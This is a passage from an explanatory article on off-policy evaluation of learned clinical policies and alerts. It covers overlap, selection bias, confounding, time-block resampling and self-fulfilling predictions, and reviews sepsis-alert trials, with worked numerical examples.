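All of these methods need *overlap*, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action the new policy would take in the same kind of situation. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) state formally that the recorded policy must give every action that matters to the evaluation a probability above zero in every possible history.

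A handwritten rule that always gives the same response breaks this condition. Suppose a rule always blocks an AI agent's requests to delete files outside its working folder. A developer wants to know whether a learned policy could safely allow some of these requests:

| Action | Probability under the rule | Probability under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
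| Allow | 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 0, undefined |

A log of 10,000 blocked requests can't answer the question. Every record has a weight of zero, so plain importance sampling gives a score of 0 regardless of the policy's true value, and the weighted version gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. FQE would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of requests. We can count from the log how often the rule interrupted the agent's work, but not how much damage it prevented.

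To avoid dividing by zero, analysts often assume that every action had at least a small probability. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes a 5% chance of a random action into its model of doctors' behaviour. This keeps the weights finite for actions doctors rarely took, but it can't supply outcomes for actions they never took.

A developer can estimate how often blocked requests would have done damage by letting some through at random, for example 1% of them. Out of 10,000 requests that the rule would block, about 100 then go ahead, each with a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If three of those 100 do damage, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. Because the requests were chosen at random, they should resemble the ones that stayed blocked. The developer also doesn't have to estimate the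 probability that a request was let through, having set it in advance.

This causes three damaging deletions, so it is reasonable only if the harm is small or reversible, or if the agent is working on a copy of the files. Randomising at 1% also adds little evidence about long sequences. If the policy would allow two such requests in a row, the data would include the outcome for only about one pair in 10,000.

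Overlap isn't enough if the records leave out details that the new policy uses. Suppose a different system allowed half of all deletion requests at random, and half of the allowed deletions did lasting damage. A new policy would allow a deletion only if a backup exists. Half the requests have one, but the log doesn't record which. The log would look the same whether all the damage came from deletions without a backup, which would make the new policy harmless, or from deletions with one, in which case every deletion the policy allowed would do damage.

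Lee and colleagues prove that more records of the same kind can't resolve this. An exact score is possible only if, for each relevant action, all the situations the log merges into one record have the same importance weight. They also give a method for choosing which extra categories to record. In 24 tests on data from a recommendation system, adding up to 64 categories per record reduced the average uncertainty in comparisons between policies by a median of 93%.

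Sepsis researchers merge situations by sorting patients into groups, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the grouping matters by sorting the same patients into 100 groups several times, from different random starts. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A score for one of these policies is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the same algorithm produced both from the same data.

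### Picking the best of 500

Developers often train many candidate policies and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 500 candidates are equally good, and each score includes an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of the 500 errors will be about 15 points on average, so the winner will look about 15 points better than it is. With 100 candidates the overestimate would be about 13 points, and with 10 it would be about 8. Training fewer candidates therefore reduces the overestimate only slowly, while halving the standard deviation of the errors halves it.

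The AI Clinician was the best of 500 versions. Its selection bias was probably smaller than the roughly 3 standard deviations expected if the versions' errors were independent. Its developers had trained and scored the versions on overlapping samples of the same patients, so the errors were correlated. If all the versions share half of the error variance, the expected bias falls to 2.1 standard deviations. The developers also chose by the lower confidence bound, which makes a version with a noisy score less likely to be chosen.

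Developers can remove this bias by scoring the chosen policy on a fresh test set of patients whose data wasn't used to train or choose it. The lucky errors that helped it win don't carry over to these patients. The AI Clinician's second database served this purpose, so luck in choosing among the 500 versions is a poor explanation for its 28-point advantage over doctors there. But if the developers see a disappointing test score and go back for another candidate, the bias returns because they are now using the test set to choose.

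Testing on new patients doesn't fix a flaw in the scoring method. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, a policy of giving no drugs looked best under weighted importance sampling, even on held-out patients across 50 random splits of the data. The untreated patients in a new sample would also be healthier than the rest, so the policy would still look good. Choosing among many candidates can make this problem worse by favouring a policy that benefits from the flaw, and that advantage carries over to new data. New data also won't include actions that doctors never take.

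### Checking whether the weights work

A *covariate balance* check tests part of the method without using outcomes. If analysts have correctly estimated how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, reweighting should make the groups that got different treatments similar in age, blood pressure and other measurements.

Suppose half of 100 patients are severely ill, and doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The vasopressor group has 40 severe and 10 mild cases. Dividing each count by the probability of treatment gives 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 severe and 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 mild, which matches the whole cohort. If the analyst wrongly assumed a 50% chance for everyone, the weighted group would still be 80% severe, and comparing it with the cohort would reveal the error. Correct weights should pass this check, but passing doesn't prove the weights are correct, because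 the groups may still differ in ways the records don't capture.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the sepsis problem that the AI Clinician made standard, with 25 possible actions and up to 18 four-hour steps. On test data, reweighting improved balance for only the first two steps. With only fluid doses, which left five possible actions, it improved balance for the first four. After that, the weighted groups were less alike than the unweighted ones.

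Spear and colleagues show that capping or self-normalising the weights, two popular ways to stabilise them, appears to improve balance throughout the stay, but that the improvement is largely illusory at later steps. After enough decisions, almost every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. Self-normalising has a similar effect when very few patients share the same sequence of treatments.

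The result could mean that the estimated probabilities are wrong, because of confounding or a poor model of what doctors do, or that the check itself is too noisy to work over so many steps. Sample size matters too, since balance in the training data also lasted for fewer steps when Spear and colleagues cut those data to the size of the test set. They had to build their own models of doctors' behaviour, so the result doesn't prove that every earlier study had bad weights. They conclude that existing studies of this kind can't be considered statistically robust under either explanation.

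### When the methods disagree

The choice of scoring method can change which policy wins. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, varying the algorithms, rewards and scoring methods. They included simple baselines that many earlier studies had left out. The table shows six of the ten policies they compared using a reward based on NEWS2 and death. Scores closer to zero are better.

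| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (RL) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning (RL) | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning (RL) | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Always giving the maximum dose of both drugs came second of ten under doubly robust estimation and ninth under weighted importance sampling. Random dosing beat three of the four RL policies under both methods. The doctors' actual average was −4.39, so random dosing also appeared to beat the doctors. If the doubly robust scores were accurate, every policy in the table would be much better than the doctors, including giving no drugs and always giving the maximum.

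The deep Q-network did well under both methods, but it agreed with doctors far less than the other RL policies did. Its agreement score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for conservative Q-learning, so its importance sampling score is probably based on very few matching patients.

Newer work has the same problem. Pei and colleagues also scored a policy modelled on the AI Clinician's approach. It scored higher than the doctors under FQE (0.646 to 0.567) but much lower under doubly robust estimation (−0.517 to 0.667), with an interval from −0.695 to 1.105. Its effective sample size was 1.0, so a single patient determined almost the whole correction.

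The researchers' own language-model policy scored best under both fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and the doubly robust estimate, and they reasonably treat agreement between the two as more informative than either score alone. But the scores aren't independent, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the FQE predictions. With an effective sample size of 1.9, there was little other evidence to correct those predictions.

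*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, published in May 2026, used three methods, and its learned policy beat the doctors under all of them:

| Method | Learned policy | Doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The methods all show an improvement, but the doctors' score more than doubles between the first row and the second. The records contain the doctors' own decisions, so their average reward is known and shouldn't depend on the method. Unless the methods counted or discounted rewards differently, at least one of them misestimates the doctors' score by far more than the improvement it reports.

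Any study can test its scoring method on the doctors' own policy, because that is the only policy whose outcomes are known. In Pei and colleagues' test group, 15.2% of patients died, which gives the doctors' policy a value of about 0.64 after discounting. FQE estimated this value at 0.567, and doubly robust estimation put it at 0.667. The FQE error of about 0.07 is more than half of the 0.118 improvement that FQE found for the new policy, and errors are likely to be larger for a policy that nobody has followed.

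Luo and colleagues also recommend scoring obviously bad policies as a check. Doing so undermines the AI Clinician developers' second piece of evidence, the low mortality among patients whose doses came closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the doses patients received and those a policy recommended. They did this for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and got a similar U-shaped curve each time. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the curves mainly showed that sicker patients get more drugs.

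## What in the records can make a learned policy look better than it is?

A learned policy can score too high even when the formula is correct and the sample is large. The reward may reflect how ill patients were before treatment. Grouping the data into blocks of time can reverse the apparent order of events. When staff act on a tool's predictions, they change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it.

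### When the reward measures how ill patients were

Suppose doctors choose between a mild and an intensive drug treatment after a stroke, and the two work equally well. With either treatment, 90% of patients recover from a minor stroke and 40% from a major one. Doctors give the mild treatment mostly to patients with minor strokes:

| | Recovered on mild treatment | Recovered on intensive treatment |
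|---|---|---|
| Minor stroke | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Major stroke | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Total | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

An evaluation model that doesn't distinguish minor from major strokes will predict that 80% of patients would recover if everyone got the mild treatment. Under the doctors, 130 of 200 patients (65%) recovered, so always giving the mild treatment appears to raise the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, when in fact it wouldn't raise it at all.

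The apparent gain disappears if we subtract from each patient's reward the chance of recovery that their severity on arrival implied. A patient who recovers from a minor stroke then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one who doesn't earns −0.9. The average reward is zero for both treatments.

If the evaluation model had fully accounted for severity, it would have shown no gain with either reward. Subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers every policy's score equally, so the difference between two policies shouldn't change. If it does, the original estimate probably mixed severity with the effect of treatment.

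*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* applied this idea to its 44,894 stroke patients, treated at 20 Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. Soon after the stroke and again at discharge, the policy chose one of six options for preventing another stroke, such as an anticoagulant with a statin. The main reward depended on each patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Some versions also penalised the policy if a patient got markedly worse within 72 hours.

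To remove severity, the study's author trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features that excluded treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward. The predictions explained about 70% of the variation in disability. The author adjusted the penalty for early worsening in a similar way. FQE then gave these estimates of the policy's gain over the doctors:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
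|---|---|---|
| Disability | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Disability and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Adjusted disability, unadjusted early worsening | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The gain of +0.0101 had a p value of 0.0002, which would normally count as strong evidence. With both parts of the reward adjusted, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, adjustment reduced the gain from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Even before adjustment, these gains were small. One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167 in these units, so +0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

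In the fourth row, the policy looks significantly worse than the doctors. In the study's interpretation, severity accounted for more than all of the original gain. The answer also depends heavily on the reward, since some reasonable-looking choices produced a significant benefit and others a significant harm.

A common sensitivity check, the *E-value*, did not detect the effect of severity on arrival, which was already in the records and affected the score through the reward. The E-value doesn't cover that route. It estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which made the result look safe because few factors are linked to roughly 18-fold differences in risk.

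The E-value was also doubtful. It is designed for risk ratios, and the study converted its gain into a risk ratio using the gain divided by its standard error. That figure grows as an estimate becomes more precise, so even a tiny gain can have a huge E-value. The study's E-value ranged from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 training runs the author counted as independent.

The adjustment could have removed some real benefit along with the severity. When the author added known treatment effects to synthetic outcomes, the adjusted reward recovered about three-quarters of them. Correcting for the study's worst-case estimate of this loss raises the gain in the third row only from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, so the adjustment is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

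Other limits are harder to correct for. The author trained a new policy for each reward, so the estimates differ partly because the policies do. The 15 runs used overlapping sets of the same patients, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable. There were only two decisions per patient, and 98.3% of the features were nearly identical at both, so the study provides little evidence about long sequences of treatment decisions. Doctors at these hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve. The single author works for JLK, a medical AI company, and used one registry, so other researchers need to repeat the test elsewhere and check the six-step checklist that the study proposes there too.

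The AI Clinician could have had this fault, though the result doesn't show that it did. Its reward was survival, which depends heavily on how ill a patient was at the start, and its 750 groups can't separate all the differences in severity. According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the AI Clinician's developers didn't report a test of this kind.

### When blocks of time reverse cause and effect

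Most researchers in this field, including the AI Clinician's developers, convert irregular records to fixed intervals, often blocks of four hours. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 offline RL studies they reviewed had used fixed intervals.

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood glucose at 12:10, finds it too high, and raises the insulin dose at 12:24. Both events fall in the block from noon to four. Averaging the glucose readings from that block would mix in the effects of the new dose, so the recommended method pairs the dose with readings from the previous block. This matches the higher dose with the patient's normal morning glucose and moves the high 12:10 reading into the next state, where it looks like a result of the extra insulin.

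Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into blocks of time reverses the apparent order of events, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips. They found about 41,000 cases in which staff responded to a high or low glucose reading by changing the dose. Half of the responses to high readings came within 14 minutes. In over 70% of the cases, the reading and the dose change fell within a single block, which reversed their apparent order, and this share rose as the blocks got longer. Averaging the readings within each block also hid many that were dangerously high or low.

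To find out how this affects learned policies, the researchers ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies of automatic insulin systems. The trial had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a policy by letting it practise directly in the simulator, and stopped at a version that was competent but imperfect. This version played the part of the clinician, so it was the behaviour policy.
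2. They used it to generate 10 million ten-minute steps of data. The time between its decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.
3. They made four versions of the data: one with the original timing, one that treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and two grouped into two-hour and four-hour blocks.
4. They trained policies on each version and tested them on six virtual patients they had kept out of training.

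The researchers trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version. *Behavioural cloning* imitates the recorded decisions. *Implicit Q-learning* and *conservative Q-learning* are designed to improve on those decisions while staying close to actions in the data.

| Training data | Performance against the behaviour policy | FQE's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Both Q-learning methods did substantially better | Fairly accurate |
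| Ten-minute steps | Only implicit Q-learning did better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No algorithm did better | Much too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Every algorithm did worse | Much too high |

Policies trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original timing. Yet fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on the grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. The policies had learned actions that worked well only in the data distorted by the grouping, and FQE scored them on the same data. A larger sample grouped the same way would have contained the same distortion.

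The ten-minute version kept events in the right order, which probably explains why FQE stayed accurate. Its policies did poorly because they had learned to rely on frequent corrections, but in the test they might have to wait up to two hours to change a dose. They learned this from data in which a two-hour infusion appeared as 12 separate decisions.

Offline RL can work. With the original timing, two of the three algorithms beat the policy that had produced their data, and retrospective evaluation predicted this reasonably well. To get these results, the researchers built the time between decisions into the training calculation instead of assuming equal steps.

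But the trial probably exaggerates the harm that blocks do in a hospital. The simulated clinician made a decision about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour block merged about four decisions. Their timing was also random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator supplied only glucose, insulin, carbohydrate intake and the time of day, while a hospital record has other measurements that might make up for some of the lost detail. The researchers also tested the policies trained on four-hour blocks only at intervals of ten minutes to two hours, so some of the loss may come from using the policies at intervals they weren't trained for. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) add that they didn't test importance sampling, which many sepsis studies use.

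A comparison on real sepsis records found much smaller differences. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies on 18,377 intensive care stays, with the data divided into blocks of one, two, four or eight hours. In their more stable set-up, policies trained on one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall. But when they scored all the policies on four-hour data, the estimates ranged only from 94.4 to 94.9, compared with 94.1 for the doctors. All these scores came from past records, so they could contain the same kind of error that Frost and colleagues found.

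A drawback of shorter blocks is that they split the same stay into more decisions, which lowers the effective sample size. In Sun and Tang's more stable set-up, the effective sample size was between 306 and 341 on eight-hour data but between 26 and 50 on one-hour data.

### When a harmful prediction stays accurate

The first two faults affect scores computed before release. A third appears once staff act on a tool's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the established term *performative prediction* for a prediction that changes the outcome it describes.

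van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

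With invented numbers, suppose the hospital has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat all of them. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but doubles survival with fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths within six months | 90 | 110 |
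| The model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's AUROC rises. The patients the model marked as likely to die now die more often, so its ranking fits the outcomes better. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude the release had gone well.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. Before release, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats patients with good predicted outcomes and the treatment never does harm, the AUROC can't fall after release. The release is harmful if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting.

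The same rise in AUROC can also be good news, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Treatment before release | Who gets treated after release | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with good predicted outcomes | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with good predicted outcomes | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
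| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions don't depend on how accurate the model was on past data, so a high AUROC in external validation gives no protection. The proof doesn't cover models with many features or hospitals that already varied treatment from patient to patient, so it leaves out most real cases. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful releases that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without extreme conditions, but the experiments don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

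Checking *calibration*, or whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would have shown a problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survived. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after release only if it left treatment unchanged or changed it where treatment made no difference. Poor calibration after release is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may also mean that the patients have changed.

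Retraining the model on the new records can remove that warning, because the model will then predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which matches what now happens. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives 9% to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model gives similar patients 0%. The new records contain no such patients who received ECMO, so they can't show whether the treatment has improved.

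Predictions about coma patients, whether from software or doctors, can look more accurate in the records than they are. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) explains that doctors may withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, and the patient then dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates cases in which the prediction changed the outcome from those in which it changed only how the outcome came about. Some patients taken off life support would have died anyway and others might have recovered, but the records show a correct prediction for all of them.

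### When a useful alert looks wrong

The records can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Staff respond to the alerts by giving fluids, which prevents 30 of the 40 cases. Only 10 alerts then count as correct, so the positive predictive value drops from 40% to 10%. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models linked to the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate, and that hospitals may therefore abandon them.

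van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC like the one Michigan found for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model could have this cause. That is possible, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for version 1's poor results. When version 1 later ran silently at four health systems, its AUROC was still as low as 0.65 at one of them, and hidden alerts can't prevent anything.

When staff act on a handwritten rule's alerts, the records can also make a learned tool look better than the rule it might replace. Suppose staff on a ward respond to NEWS alerts but don't see the learned tool's alerts. NEWS flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent 30 of those cases. The learned tool flags 100 other patients, and 20 of them deteriorate. In the records, 20% of the tool's alerts look correct, compared with only 10% of the NEWS alerts. If the ward replaced NEWS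 with the tool, it could lose the 30 cases that staff had been preventing. A model trained on these records could also learn that patients with high NEWS scores are fairly safe, even though they are safe only because staff respond to the score.

The bias can instead favour the tool already in use, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests and antibiotics that researchers use to define sepsis. Researchers therefore need to know which tools staff were acting on when the hospital collected the records.

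Updating a model on outcomes it influenced can cause further errors. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which users relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model's false-positive rate rose after it was trained on the resulting data. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models don't treat a prevented event as a wrong prediction, but they need data from randomised trials or records that include every important confounder.

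### Which tests reveal which fault

| Test | Severity in the reward | Order reversed by blocks | Predictions that change outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients or a new hospital, with the same reward and blocks | No | No | No |
| Scoring again with severity removed from the reward | Usually | No | No |
| Training and scoring again with the original timing | No | Usually | No |
| Realistic simulator | Yes, if it models severity and treatment correctly | Yes, if the timing is realistic | Only if it models how staff respond |
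| Silent running | No | Partly, if the policy gives odd advice on live data | No, but it gives a baseline for accuracy without the tool's influence |
| Outcomes before and after release | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Randomised trial that measures patient outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before-and-after comparisons help only partly, because other changes in the hospital can also affect outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get access to the model. Such a trial can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that the model may be out of date by the end. If the policy failed to help, the trial also wouldn't show which fault had misled the researchers, so they would still need the narrower tests.

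## Have learned tools or handwritten rules improved outcomes in trials?

Learned tools and handwritten rules have each improved outcomes in a few trials. The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert tested a handwritten rule and reported fewer deaths, but only after statistical adjustment. Randomised trials of learned sepsis alerts have been much smaller, with mixed results. The largest studies that report fewer deaths with a learned alert were not randomised.

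Supporters of learned tools could object that critics want randomised trials before a learned tool replaces a rule, even though hospitals often adopted the rule without one. These results help to test that objection.

### Handwritten sepsis alerts

Arabi and colleagues ran the SCREEN trial on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Their software raised an alert when a patient met two of the three qSOFA items within 12 hours. The patient's nurse and doctor were expected to acknowledge the alert and assess the patient, and the software suggested tests and treatments. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospitals also trained ward staff to respond, so the trial tested the combination of the rule, the suggestions and the training.

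The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design. Every ward started with the alerts hidden, and groups of wards switched to visible alerts at randomly assigned times until all had them. The comparison group was therefore patients on wards where the software ran but staff normally didn't see its alerts.

Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* covers 60,055 patients. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those with hidden alerts. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

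An example with invented numbers shows how equal death rates can hide a benefit. Suppose patients become sicker during the trial, while more and more wards switch to visible alerts:

| | Deaths, hidden alerts | Deaths, visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Later months | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) |
| Total | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

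The alert cuts deaths by a quarter in both periods, but the totals are identical because most patients with visible alerts came in the later period. Something similar probably happened in SCREEN, which ran through the pandemic. In that trial, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Adjusting for time was therefore right, but the whole benefit depends on the statistical model having made that adjustment correctly.

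The benefit also looks surprisingly large for such modest changes in care. One death avoided per 206 patients is about 143 deaths avoided in total. If all of those were among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, the alerts saved about 3 in 100 of them. But compared with patients whose alerts were hidden, only about 8 more in 100 got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 9 more in 100 got new antibiotics during their stay. These treatment figures are unadjusted, and staff may have helped patients in other ways.

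SCREEN also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds were 30% higher for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, 20% higher for starting kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis, and 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call.

An earlier randomised trial of a handwritten alert, at an American teaching hospital, found no benefit. The alert paged a specialist nurse and, for some patients, the doctors when a patient had signs of infection, at least three SIRS signs and evidence of organ dysfunction. Among patients whose alert was sent, 35.0% had new antibiotic orders within three hours, compared with 36.7% of those whose alert was not sent. In-hospital mortality was 6.2% with the alert sent and 6.8% without, not a significant difference.

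Reviewers judged about 61% of the alerts correct, so false alerts were not the main problem. But two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when the alert fired, and many of the doctors surveyed said it hadn't detected a real change in the patient's condition. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for 3,000 hospital stays, but the hospital's quality committee ended randomisation after 1,123 to extend the alert to every eligible patient.

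*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts of any type, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 0.84 times as high with an alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. The search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN's results came out. SCREEN's estimate for all ward patients is similar and much more precise, which strengthens the case for alerts, but the doubts about SCREEN's adjustment remain.

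Studies of routine use show why randomisation matters. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) found that deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four British hospital trusts studied after they introduced digital screening. After the researchers adjusted for patient mix, admission patterns and existing trends, the fall was statistically significant at only one trust. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, also based on an evaluation of routine use, reports a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients.

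### Learned sepsis alerts

The largest study of a learned sepsis alert in use is Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom it had flagged before they got antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert, fewer patients died, and patients had less organ failure and shorter stays.

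The comparison group was therefore other flagged patients, and nobody assigned the confirmations at random. Clinicians may be quicker to confirm an alert when the case is clear or the ward is quiet. A patient with unusual symptoms may be more likely to have the alert dismissed and also harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the records may not capture these factors. Even without confounding, the result would show the value of responding to an alert, not of installing the system.

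*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless calls this study a "trial" and attributes much of TREWS's success to the clinicians who helped design it. The study didn't test that explanation, though it is plausible. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the system.

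In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a learned model. They studied 5,065 patients from the 705 days before the alert went live and 1,152 from the 145 days after. COMPOSER alerts nurses, who decide whether to tell a doctor, and it labels a case indeterminate if the patient differs too much from those in its training data.

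Deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers' statistical model predicted a rise to 11.4% without the alert, so they estimate that the alert reduced deaths by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. More than half of that estimate comes from the predicted rise, which nobody can check because both departments used the alert. A rise is plausible, since the alert ran from December to April. But the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two sites.

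The study also counted only patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert itself may have helped some patients meet it, as with version 2 of Epic's model. Sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the extra cases were mild, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved nobody. But patients' severity scores and lactate levels were similar in both periods, so extra mild cases are less likely to explain the whole result.

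Randomised trials of learned sepsis alerts avoid most of these problems, but the trials are small. The table draws on Boussina and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* and *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025). The comparison group in each trial received usual care without the learned alert.

| Setting | Patients analysed | Result with the alert, compared with usual care |
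|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 142 | Fewer deaths and shorter stays |
| One emergency department, using Epic's score | 598 | Antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, instead of 22.5 |
| Thai hospital | 574 | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour, instead of 60.1% |
| Four children's emergency departments in Colorado | 1,331 | 39.0% had antibiotics and fluid within an hour, instead of 38.9% |

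The result in the second row is striking because Michigan's researchers found Epic's score so inaccurate. In this trial, the software also automatically notified a pharmacist, so someone other than the busy doctor and nurse could speed up the antibiotics. The trial can't separate the score's effect from the pharmacist's, but it suggests that a mediocre prediction can help if somebody is ready to act on it.

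Doctors and nurses in Colorado called the alert valuable and unobtrusive, and their departments were still using it six months after the trial. But the alert, which was meant to identify children before they went into septic shock, made no measurable difference to treatment or to how many went into shock. The confidence intervals were wide, and the odds of shock with the alert could have been anywhere from about half to two and a half times the odds without it.

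Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, randomly assigned 305 patients either to visible alerts or to standard care with the predictions hidden. They did this mainly to measure the model's accuracy without its alerts influencing treatment, so the trial is not a test of patient outcomes.

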